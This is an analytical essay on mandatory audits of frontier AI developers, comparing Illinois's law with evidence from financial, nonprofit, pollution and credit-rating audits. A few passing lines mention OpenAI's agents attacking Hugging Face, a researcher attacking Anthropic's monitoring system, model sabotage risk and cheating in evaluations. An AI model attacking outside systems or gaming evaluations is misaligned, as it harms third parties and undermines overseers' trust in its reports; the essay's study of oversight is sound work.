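Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a different remedy in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A government would set the results it wants and license several private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would compete by cutting costs and improving their methods. The government would watch five or ten regulators instead of perhaps a thousand companies. If it punished lenient regulators, competition would reward efficiency rather than leniency.

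The weak point is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that a private regulator might help its clients cheat on the government's goals. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical study of the incentives, suggests that even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of the regulators in a large market. This is a conjecture, because the study's model does not include capture. Clark and Hadfield's later *Regulatory Markets* (2023) adds that competition is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a given type of AI, which is close to the situation at the frontier.

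Rules meant to keep out bad auditors can also keep out small ones. Registration, insurance, secure offices and a compliance department burden a nonprofit the size of METR far more than a global consulting firm. Accenture can absorb such costs, and according to Kalkar and colleagues, it has already partnered with Anthropic to set up an evaluation practice. Auditors can also be sued. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors, who have much less capital than developers, might refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of liability, and it recommends narrow legal protection for those who work in good faith.

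Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, warn that if barriers to entry are very low, training bodies may compete by certifying people faster and more cheaply unless governments set a minimum standard. If entry costs are instead excluding small groups, large firms will sign nearly all the audits, and nonprofits will appear as subcontractors or not at all.

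Conflict-of-interest rules could exclude the people who know most. The Malackowskis think Illinois forbids audits by laboratories with research ties to the developer. They seem to overread the act, which mentions only a financial interest, but California's broader rule could have roughly the effect they describe. Many specialists also own shares in AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* would therefore ban only lead auditors from directly holding shares in the audited company, and require everyone else to disclose their holdings. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests requiring people to sell their shares, or capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

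Accounting theory gives no general answer on how strict independence rules should be. In the model in *How Is the Audit Market Affected*, banning auditors from selling other services can raise or lower audit quality. Disqualifying evaluators is a concern only if no equally good evaluators could replace them. That concern would look justified if METR and Apollo had to decline audit contracts and most of them went to firms with no record of work on frontier models.

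The effect on donors is the most speculative. A foundation that supports METR might decide that the state is now handling the problem, or it might just as easily decide that somebody needs to check the new audits. If funders gave less after 2028 and cited the law as their reason, that would be fairly clear evidence of displacement.

### Where would the people come from?

Paid audit work could also draw scarce specialists away from public-interest research. How much this would harm that research depends on which specialists leave.

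Suppose 300 people have the skills to examine a frontier developer. Of these, 100 do independent research at nonprofits and universities, and 200 work for developers and commercial firms. A new law requires six developers to buy an audit, and each audit occupies 20 specialists all year, so the audits need 120 people, or 40 per cent of the field. Later, newly trained specialists fill the vacant posts in proportion to where the vacancies are. Once those posts are full, a third of the remaining newcomers go into independent research, the same share as before.

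| Where the 120 auditors come from | Independent researchers left at first | After 60 newcomers | After 180 newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and commercial firms only | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Both groups, in proportion to size | 60 | 80 | 120 |
| Half from independent research | 40 | 70 | 120 |
| Independent research first | 0 | 50 | 120 |

With exactly 120 newcomers, every row would return to 100. A training effort as large as the whole audit workforce would only restore independent research to its starting point, with fewer researchers in the meantime. Independence rules push towards the lower rows because specialists at developers often own shares in their employers, so the recruits with the fewest conflicts of interest are those at nonprofits and universities.

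The last two columns apply only if somebody still funds the empty research posts. If donors had stopped funding the posts, the newcomers would join developers and audit firms, and the second row would stay at 60.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption of 20 specialists per audit. In a compliance audit, accountants could fill 15 of those places, so the six audits would need only 30 specialists. If 10 of those came from independent research, 90 researchers would remain. A law with modest demands therefore does little damage to research, but it also trains few people who can test a frontier model. Compulsory model evaluations every four months, like those in the Massachusetts bill, would draw many more researchers away at first, but might eventually pay for many more.

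The pool may also be less fixed than the example assumes. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes extra training for academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills and would benefit from the income. Someone who audits for two months a year can still do research for the other ten.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 increased US public companies' demand for financial auditors. *Regulatory Spillovers in Common Audit Markets* (Duguay et al., 2019) found that private companies and nonprofits at first bought fewer audit services or paid more for them, and that the number of suppliers to nonprofits grew later. Chicago Booth's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Led to Pricier Audits for Everyone* explains that accounting firms moved staff from a shared pool to the contracts with the highest returns. The equivalent in AI would be researchers leaving nonprofits for audit firms in 2027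 and 2028, followed soon by fewer independent studies.

### What the two sides disagree about

Auditors aren't ready for a mandate, and the best argument for one takes that into account. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments start by requiring audits of the AI they buy, and it presents a broader legal requirement as a hedge in case market pressure is too weak. It could be too weak because some developers sell little to the business customers who might insist on an audit, and some may see an advantage in cutting corners. The paper also recommends regular public estimates of how many good audits the field can deliver, because auditors who face more demand than they can meet have an incentive to cut corners too.

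*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives a more confident assessment of Illinois's law. It argues that the audit is modest, that everyone has enough time to prepare, and that the law should act as a "catalyst" for expertise and standards.

Critics object to audit mandates for different reasons. NetChoice, a technology trade association, told Illinois legislators in May 2026 that the bill required audits for which there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) calls the result "theater" and asks for an independent study of whether qualified evaluators exist before any duty begins. Terzis and colleagues fear almost the opposite, that skilled people have already worked out how to audit algorithms and a mandate will give the job to others.

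Much of this disagreement is about facts. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, pointed to a "developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms and large accounting firms, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. NetChoice says that no credible ecosystem exists. They seem to be counting different things. Plenty of firms can compare a company's conduct with its written promises, but very few can also judge whether a frontier model is safe. The Illinois act mainly requires that comparison, which supports Didech's view.

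The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights admits that several developers' frameworks contain promises too vague to audit, such as saying the company may seek outside advice. NetChoice is right on that point, although the remedy could be firmer frameworks rather than no audits. The first audits will show whether 18 months was enough time, and later years will show whether developers cut back their voluntary testing.

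More data would not settle other disagreements. NetChoice treats each dollar spent on compliance as a dollar lost to research on AI capabilities and safety. Many Americans would accept that trade-off. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 per cent favoured compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers even if they slowed development.

The two sides also value a weak audit differently. The centre at NYU sees it as modest but real accountability that other states can strengthen, while NetChoice sees only the appearance of accountability. Researchers could measure how far customers and investors would over-trust a clean report, but people would still disagree about how much misplaced trust is acceptable while auditors learn to do the work.

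Supporters of outside checking also disagree about whom it should serve. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for dependable assurance for companies, policymakers, investors, insurers and the public. Kalkar and colleagues think that current plans focus too much on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and want evaluators to examine everyday harms in the places where people use AI. Hartmann and colleagues want researchers, journalists and civil-society groups to have access without a contract with the company, so they can look for harms that a compliance audit would not. If Illinois produced ten excellent audit firms but every university group lost its access, people who agreed on those facts could still disagree about whether the result was a success, depending on whether they wanted dependable assurance or public scrutiny.

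## What happened when companies were required to buy financial audits?

Financial auditing has the longest record of mandatory outside audits, but companies were hiring auditors long before the law required it. Dedman and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, trace voluntary audits in Britain back to the fourteenth century, some 500 years before Parliament made them compulsory in 1844. They also cite a 1926 sample of 165 American companies, in which 79 per cent of those on the New York Stock Exchange and 48 per cent of those traded over the counter bought an audit. The Malackowskis credit the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 with building up the profession, although most of the New York Stock Exchange companies in that sample were already buying audits.

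The effect of a mandate is therefore what it adds to or takes away from the audits companies would have bought anyway. Measuring that effect requires comparing similar companies that the law treats differently. European company law makes this possible because its audit requirement depends on a company's size.

### Either side of a size threshold

Since the 1980s, EU law has required limited-liability companies, including private ones, to buy an audit of their accounts. Member states may exempt private companies that fall below two of three limits, on total assets, sales and number of employees. Each country chooses its own limits and can change them. German companies just above the limits closely resemble those just below, except that only the larger ones must buy an audit, so the law is the most likely cause of any sudden difference in behaviour at the limits.

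In the working paper *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors*, Breuer, Le and Vetter (2023) compared German companies on either side of these limits. They also compared audit markets across the EU by the share of industrial companies that the limits made subject to the law.

The cross-country comparison is harder to get right, because a government might set its limits to suit its own economy and some companies deliberately stay small to escape the rules. *How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-wide Resource Allocation?*, Breuer's earlier study of the same limits, dealt with this by applying every country's limits to one standard mix of company sizes for each industry. A limit of 50 employees, for example, covers more companies in a labour-intensive industry than in one that relies on machinery. This method separates the effect of the limits themselves from most of the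 differences between national economies.

In a ProMarket article, Breuer, Le and Vetter report that larger companies are more likely to buy an audit even without a legal duty, because they have more complicated finances and more outsiders to satisfy. But the probability of buying one jumps by 63 percentage points at the German threshold for mandatory audits, so no more than about 37 per cent of companies just below it can have been buying an audit by choice.

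The audit industry grew to meet this demand. For every 10-point rise in the share of companies covered, a country had 7 per cent more audit firms. Market concentration fell by 9 per cent on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. Squaring gives large firms most of the weight, so tiny entrants barely affect the index. It would fall by roughly 9 per cent if every established firm lost a twentieth of its market share.

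The established firms lost market share but did not shrink, because the whole market was growing. With the same 10-point rise, a given audit firm had 2.5 per cent more clients and 3 per cent more employees, while its average client became 5.8 per cent smaller. On the measure that is easiest to count, the mandate created auditors.

### Why more auditors came with cheaper audits

In German employment records, the number of auditors rose with the mandate, but their average pay fell. This is puzzling because extra demand for a skilled profession would normally push pay up.

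Breuer and colleagues explain the effect of audit mandates by the range of audits companies can buy. The law requires a company to have an audit but lets it choose the auditor. Companies that never wanted an audit look for a cheap one, and small new audit firms with less experienced staff open to serve them. Among German companies that had an audit, those just above the threshold for mandatory audits were much less likely to use one of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) than those just below it, which were buying audits voluntarily. As the mandate widened, the average audit firm in a country became, if anything, smaller, even though existing firms grew, because so many of the new firms were small.

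An invented example shows how entry and lower average quality go together. Without a law, 30 of 100 companies just above the threshold would buy an audit for €20,000 each, and half of those would choose a Big Four firm. The law makes the other 70 buy audits too, at €8,000 each. Most of them choose small local firms, but seven choose a Big Four firm. The average fee falls from €20,000 to €11,600, and the Big Four's share of the audits falls from 50 per cent to 22 per cent. The companies that wanted a thorough audit still get one, and the Big Four have gained seven clients.

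Both averages would also have fallen if some of the original 30 had switched to a cheaper auditor once a basic audit became the norm. That would be displacement, whereas the example shows only dilution. Either could lower the Big Four's share. The growth of existing audit firms makes large-scale switching of this kind less likely but doesn't rule it out. For frontier AI, dilution would leave METR and Apollo working as before while the number of compliance auditors grew.

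The evidence on quality is also indirect. Breuer and colleagues inferred quality from Big Four status, pay and experience, not from how many errors each auditor missed, and each of these measures could mislead. Big Four firms may look better partly because better-run companies hire them. Average pay falls whenever a profession hires many young people at once, and their inexperience is temporary. The German comparison also concerns companies close to the threshold, so it provides little evidence of how the mandate affected much larger ones.

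Breuer and colleagues also looked for wider benefits but found no significant gains in productivity, tax collection or well-being. This fits their reading that many of the added audits were poor. It is also consistent with the mandate making small companies' accounts more accurate without much effect on anything as broad as national productivity. Breuer had earlier found that requiring audits of another 10 per cent of the firms in an industry cut the rate at which new companies entered it by 11 per cent, with no sign of an offsetting benefit to others in the industry.

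More direct evidence that reluctant companies buy less comes from Britain, where the law changed in the opposite direction.

### What compulsion had hidden

From 1967 to 1994, every private company in the UK had to have an audit. Parliament then exempted the very smallest, and in January 2004 it extended the exemption to companies that met two of three conditions: sales of no more than £5.6 million, assets of no more than £2.8 million and no more than 50 employees. Thousands of companies that had been required to buy audits could now choose whether to buy them.

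Lennox and Pittman followed 5,139 companies whose audits had become voluntary. In the first year, 3,440 of them (67 per cent) kept their audit and 1,699 dropped it. They then looked at what happened to the companies' credit ratings.

The companies that kept their audit were audited in both 2003 and 2004, so outsiders had as much reason to trust their accounts as before. The only change was that outsiders could now see that these companies wanted an audit. Their ratings improved, even after Lennox and Pittman accounted for changes in the economy and in the companies' own size and performance. They concluded that the upgrade measures the value of showing that a company wants an audit, which outsiders couldn't see when audits were mandatory.

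Ratings fell for companies that dropped their audit, both because dropping it made a bad impression and because their accounts were no longer checked. The size of the fall therefore can't be used to measure the effect of the bad impression alone.

Even the upgrades may not be due entirely to the signal that companies sent by choosing to be audited. Once some small companies had dropped their audits, a rating agency could no longer assume that every small company's accounts had been audited, so audited accounts may have looked better by comparison, whatever the choice revealed about the company. Raters also had reason to be cautious about small British companies that dropped their audits, because these companies tended to report their results less conservatively than those that kept them. This helps to explain why they showed higher profits but received lower credit scores.

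Lennox and Pittman also compared audit fees in 2003, the last year these companies had to buy audits. According to ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory audits*, companies that were about to drop their audits paid an average of £4,270, while those that would keep them paid £5,680. The gap of about a quarter persisted after adjusting for the size of the company and of its audit firm. Breuer and colleagues inferred from the German data that reluctant companies bought less auditing, and here the same behaviour was observed in companies that soon dropped their audits. The mandate therefore did not make all audits alike. Even so, rating agencies revised their view of both groups when the choice became public, so they had apparently not learned everything they could from the fees.

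Rating agencies still cared about audits a decade later. In Accountancy Age's *Unaudited accounts risk credit rating and wider economy* (2016), Colin Sanders of the credit agency Graydon warned that companies that dropped their audits after the exemption threshold rose to £10.2 million in sales could find it harder to get credit. But agencies could reward audits out of habit, so neither the upgrades nor the warning shows that audited companies were more likely to repay their debts.

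Interest rates are a more demanding test, because a lender that misjudges a company loses money. Ichev, Koren and colleagues (2026), in *Cost of debt for private firms revisited*, studied 7,420 small private firms that were not required to have an audit between 2006 and 2022. Those that chose an audit paid interest rates about 1.7 percentage points higher than those that did not, and the gap was larger in some versions of the analysis. Their earnings also predicted their future performance less well. Ichev and colleagues conclude that riskier firms buy audits because they could not otherwise borrow, and that lenders charge them for the risk. Hiring a Big Four auditor made no difference to the pattern, which is a further reason to be cautious about using Big Four status as a measure of quality.

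This result and the British one could both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. Dedman and colleagues followed 6,274 companies that became exempt in 2004 and found that a company was more likely to keep its audit if it was riskier, wanted to raise capital or had greater potential for conflict between its managers and its owners or lenders. Companies that had paid for a higher level of assurance while audits were compulsory were also more likely to keep them. So the decision to buy an audit can reflect confidence or pressure from people who would otherwise stop dealing with the company. Rating agencies in Britain seem to have given more weight to confidence, while lenders to the firms Ichev and colleagues studied gave more weight to pressure.

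Voluntary scrutiny of AI developers is ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic let a METR researcher attack its monitoring system when it was not responding to any public crisis. OpenAI invited METR in after OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face. An outsider who took both invitations as evidence of a careful company would be reading too much into at least one of them. A mandate would remove some of the information outsiders get from seeing which companies volunteer, but perhaps less than the British upgrades suggest.

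Dedman and colleagues also followed companies until 2006 and found a strong drift away from audits. Some companies evidently needed time to react to their new freedom, so the 67 per cent who kept an audit in the first year is probably too high an estimate of how many wanted one. That figure also comes after decades of compulsion, so we can't tell from it how many companies would have bought audits if the law had never existed. This is only modest encouragement for legislators who hope that a few years of compulsory AI audits will create a lasting habit.

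### What happened when auditors lost their captive clients

Mandates may bring in reluctant clients who want cheap work, but an American reform suggests that removing those clients lowers standards rather than raising them.

US nonprofits that spend more than a certain amount of federal grant money in a year must hire an auditor, whom they choose themselves. The auditor checks their accounts and whether they complied with the grant rules, so this audit resembles the Illinois audit more than an ordinary financial audit does. For financial years starting after late December 2014, the government raised the threshold from $500,000 to $750,000, which exempted about a tenth of the nonprofits previously covered. *Contagious Deregulation* (Hajda, Kalmenovitz and Xu, 2024) uses the audit reports to study how this change affected audits of the nonprofits that were still covered.

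The study compared auditors who had at least one client below the new threshold with auditors who had none below it but had one below $1.5 million. The auditors in the first group lost between 1.6 and 1.9 clients on average. They then became much more lenient with their remaining clients. Their negative opinions fell by up to 41 per cent, and their adverse opinions, which auditors reserve for severe breaches, fell by 84 per cent.

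Auditors had good reason to fear giving a negative opinion. A client that received one was 17.1 per cent more likely to lose access to large grants, and if it kept its funding it was 11.2 per cent more likely to change auditor. Better behaviour by the remaining clients is an unlikely explanation for the drop in negative opinions, because Hajda and colleagues found that the drop persisted when they followed the same clients over time and when they looked only at clients with large grants both before and after the reform.

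The small clients therefore gave auditors enough other income to risk offending a large client, a benefit that fees and Big Four shares would not reveal. On this evidence, a mandate can lower the average quality of audits by adding reluctant buyers while making auditors more independent of the large clients who matter most. Hajda and colleagues estimate from a model that, if a negative opinion carried no recurring cost for the auditor, the rate of such opinions would rise from 8.2 to 19.1 per cent. They offer this as a rough picture of what government auditors, with no clients to lose, might do (see "Does it help if the audited company does not choose or pay the auditor?").

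The average auditor in the data had only 3.8 clients. An auditor of frontier developers would probably have fewer, without many small ones to fall back on (see "Can a market with so few clients support independent auditors?").

### How far the lesson carries to frontier AI

The surge in cheap audits in Europe came from thousands of small companies that did not want to be audited. The Illinois mandate will cover only a few very large companies, and some of them, including Anthropic, have asked for compulsory checks. Large companies that want audits have little reason to look for a small local auditor. Even in Germany, the largest companies behave differently from those near the threshold. WPK, the German chamber of public accountants, reports that audits of companies active on the capital markets remain very highly concentrated among the Big Four, although the Big Four's share is falling and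 more of these companies are moving to smaller auditors than to larger ones.

So Illinois's own requirement is unlikely to create many tiny AI audit firms. Breuer's finding that audit mandates deter new companies probably doesn't apply there either, because the revenue threshold is far above what a new company earns and a frontier developer has no sensible way to stay under it.

Size is a poor guide to a company's willingness to buy an AI safety audit, however. Large companies want financial audits because their shareholders and lenders insist on them. A safety audit mainly protects people outside the company, and so far few investors have made their money conditional on one. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could be as reluctant as a German manufacturer just over the threshold. It could also support a mandate without wanting a thorough audit, for example because it already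 does most of what the law requires and its rivals don't. A law that covers so few companies also can't rely on the willing majority. If it covers six and one buys the cheapest audit it can find, that is a sixth of the market, and possibly the company that most needed checking.

The gap between a cheap audit and a good one could also be wider for AI than for finance. European companies chose among auditors from an established profession with common standards, and those auditors still differed widely in price and experience. AI auditing has no such profession yet, so nothing sets a minimum standard for the audit a developer in Illinois buys.

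Average pay fell in Germany, which suggests that firms could readily find people for the simpler audits. But after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in the US, demand for auditors exceeded supply (see "Do stricter entry rules improve auditors or cause shortages?"). Both could happen at once in AI auditing, with compliance work expanding quickly and cheaply while model testers stay scarce. The European mandates provide little evidence about what happens when a law requires a skill that few people have.

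Illinois has an advantage over the European rules because far more people will read the audit reports. Few outsiders study a small manufacturer's audit, but journalists, researchers, rival developers and the Attorney General will all have reason to read the published version of a report on OpenAI or Google and to notice who signed it. That should help a developer get credit for an unusually demanding audit, if readers can recognise one. Even the British rating agencies, whose business was judging companies, seem to have missed much of what a 25% fee gap could have shown them.

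## Does it help if the audited company does not choose or pay the auditor?

Hajda and colleagues' model of American nonprofit audits suggested that auditors with no client to lose would give negative opinions more than twice as often. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested something close to that on real audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories, had outsiders repeat some of the measurements, and looked at whether the factories polluted less.

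### Audits that cost less than the tests

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required yearly environmental audits of plants with high pollution potential, because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

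The scheme had more safeguards than Illinois has written for AI auditors. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the economists that the audits were unreliable. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and plants and auditors both said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably making up readings.

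The mandate had created auditors, and in the first year of the experiment 42 firms were auditing the plants in the study. But the plants could influence these firms' findings, so the state still lacked independent auditors.

### The same firms under two contracts

The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed a private audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For the audit years 2009 and 2010, the economists moved 233 randomly chosen plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

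Under the new system, each plant had to accept an audit firm chosen at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, regardless of the findings. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, at the same points in the plant and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check, but the visits were unannounced. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

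Late in the second year the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this could happen. For particulate matter (soot and dust), auditors whom the plants had hired reported 7 per cent of plants over the legal limit. The re-checks put the figure at 59 per cent. The auditors' readings also bunched suspiciously just below the limit:

| Share of particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
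|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Auditor assigned, paid from the pool and re-checked | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80 per cent, though the bunching in the second row suggests that some auditors were still making numbers up.

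More honest audit firms might have volunteered for the new system, which would make it look better than it was. To check this, the economists compared the work of firms that operated under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant it had been assigned than at a plant that had hired it. The gap across all firms was 15 points, so which firms volunteered does not explain the result. On a more demanding measure, which subtracts each re-check from the auditor's reading, the same-firm gap pointed the same way but was too imprecise to rule out chance at the usual standard.

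The study's most useful finding for anyone designing an AI audit law is that the same certified firms reported differently depending on who picked them, who paid them and whether anyone would check their work. Gujarat got more independent auditing from the firms it already had. Having to report honestly did not put auditors off, since more applied each year than the new system had room for.

About six months after the last audit, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The average difference also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Limiting the influence of the top 1 per cent of readings cuts it to 0.11,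 although the economists had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The regulator's penalties explain the pattern. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Accurate reports changed behaviour where somebody was likely to act on them. In Illinois, an accurate report exposes an AI developer to a first penalty of at most $1 million, so better auditors alone might not change much there.

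In a parallel trial, extra government inspectors raised the number of visits per plant from roughly two to four a year. According to preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the study's funder, the regulator cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

### What the experiment cannot settle

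The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can keep a higher fee or share it with the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors can win business by being known as lenient, even with re-checks. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements.

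There are two clues about which parts of the reform mattered. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This is a comparison over time, so something else could have changed at the same moment. Audit firms that had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at plants that had hired them directly, perhaps because they now expected checks there too. Neither result isolates the effect of who chooses the auditor, so a legislature that copied only the random assignment would be going beyond the evidence.

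The setting was also favourable, because laboratories can measure a pollutant, many firms could do the work, and research grants paid the fees. The fees were nearly double the market price. The extra work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees, against 21,000 in extra pay, so on average the higher fee was not a reward for honesty, but someone still had to pay it. Two years may also have been too short for plants and auditors to find ways round the system. The economists mention that re-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

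### What Gujarat kept, and who copied it

Gujarat adopted most of the package statewide in 2015. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network that ran the experiment, software now picks the auditor at random so that neither the plant nor an official can influence the choice. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the auditors' work is double-checked. The state kept the flat fee, but the money now comes from the plant instead of grants. Neither account lists the accuracy bonus as part of the statewide scheme.

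The Gujarat Pollution Control Board was still assigning auditors by random draw for 2020–21, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020). But in 2022 the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, the national audit office, found problems in the audit reports. It examined reports on 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019. Only six calculated the total load of air pollution, and five of those did so incorrectly. Some readings did not match the regulator's own inspections or the continuous monitors on the chimneys, and the public could not see the reports. The office concluded that "the very purpose of the EAS [Environment Audit Scheme] is defeated".

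That verdict doesn't show that auditors had gone back to lying. The units included refineries and power stations, which are far larger than the plants in the experiment, and the state replied that its limits apply to concentrations, not total load. But the regulator had not challenged auditors over the missing figures, and the state had abolished 223 of the regulator's posts in 2018. Even when auditors are assigned, someone still needs to read their reports.

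Other governments have borrowed the idea more often than the whole design. 3ie, the nonprofit that funded the study, reports that India's 2018 clean air programme encouraged other states to copy the scheme and that guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency cited the research. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) ordered random assignment of environmental auditors nationwide. But its rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's jobs, which seems to let plants commission their own. Only auditors assigned by a government body get an express right to enter a site and take samples. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and, as Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out, don't mention conflicts of interest arising from how auditors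 are paid.

### What happened when credit-rating agencies changed who paid

Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, once earned their money from investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. In between, a company's bond could have ratings from both Moody's, which charged the company, and S&P, which did not.

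*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P until S&P also started charging issuers, after which the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The average rise was a fifth of a rating category, enough to lower the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

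This isolates the effect of payment better than the Gujarat experiment does, and the effect is much smaller than the fabrication there. The higher ratings may not have been worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those paid by investors. Perhaps the fees funded better analysis, or issuers shared more information with an agency they had hired.

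Having someone other than the audited company pay doesn't guarantee neutrality. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that ratings paid for by investors shift towards what investors prefer. This is a reason not to call AI audits independent just because a developer's shareholders or insurers fund them. A payer with no stake in the result would be better but is hard to find.

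### Choosing and paying AI auditors

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that AI audits are especially vulnerable to developers shopping for a lenient auditor, because audit standards are unclear and audit tools vary between developers. Illinois lets developers choose their own auditor. The social network X has already changed auditors under the EU's platform rules (see "What happened where audits of algorithms are already compulsory?").

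Several papers favour auditors whom the audited company does not choose. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a regulator or accreditation body select AI auditors, a central fund pay them, and a board oversee them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures for general-purpose AI, suggests giving early access to a group of auditors with varied interests whom the developer has not picked. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) reserves its highest grade of independence from the client for auditors whom someone else appoints and pays, and who have enforceable rights of access. METR takes no fee from developers but would miss that grade because it works by invitation.

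Choosing auditors at random is simplest where they are interchangeable, as certified pollution samplers more or less are. With perhaps six AI developers and a handful of qualified groups, conflicts of interest could leave only one or two auditors to choose from (see "Can a market with so few clients support independent auditors?"). A public body could instead match auditors to developers by expertise, perhaps from California's list of IVOs once one exists. According to *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), public appointment would probably reduce conflicts of interest but add bureaucracy, which could delay audits and limit their supply. An appointed auditor could still be compromised if it sells the developer other services.

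Auditor assignments should probably last longer than a year. Duflo and colleagues recommend this where an auditor has to spend time learning a client's business, and Apollo's evaluators needed four months for one study at OpenAI. Duflo and colleagues also accept that auditors have more reputation to protect in a market with few of them, even if clients hire them, but add that American experience shows reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

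Payment looks easier to reform. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running its act. Legislators could add the price of the audits to that charge and have the state pay the auditors. This levy would resemble the pooled industry funding that Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested. A levy set by law would be safer than voluntary contributions, which developers could threaten to withdraw if they disliked the auditors' work. Setting the price would be difficult. A flat fee suited plants of similar size, but a fee that covers a thorough audit of a small developer might pay for only a superficial one at Google. A fee set too low would recreate the conditions that led auditors in Gujarat to skip the tests.

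A developer may also be less open with an auditor it didn't choose. A factory cannot hide its chimney from someone measuring emissions, but an AI developer has much control over which documents and which version of a model an outsider sees. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* notes that companies can game an audit by disclosing selectively. Having someone else choose and pay the auditor could therefore make developers less candid, unless the law gives assigned auditors strong rights of access.

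### Re-checking when there is no single number

Re-checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could sample the same chimney ten days later and expect roughly the same figure. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol changed about 25-fold depending on how cheating was scored, so two honest teams that scored it differently could disagree by as much. An Illinois audit ends in a judgement that the developer "substantially complied" rather than a number.

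The nearest AI equivalent to the re-checks in Gujarat is a second opinion on the same evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists early examples, including METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems. These arrangements were voluntary, and rivals have their own reasons to be harsh or gentle with each other. The engineering college that did the re-checks in Gujarat never audited plants of that kind, so it wasn't competing for the work.

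With six audits a year, re-checking 20 per cent would mean re-checking about one, and most auditors would rightly expect theirs not to be chosen. Re-checking a fifth of the conclusions in every audit, drawn after the auditor has signed the report, would mean that every auditor faced a re-check. Illinois would have to change its act first, because it lets a developer forbid its auditor to take notes or copies. A re-checker might therefore find very little in the auditor's files and would need its own right to see the originals.

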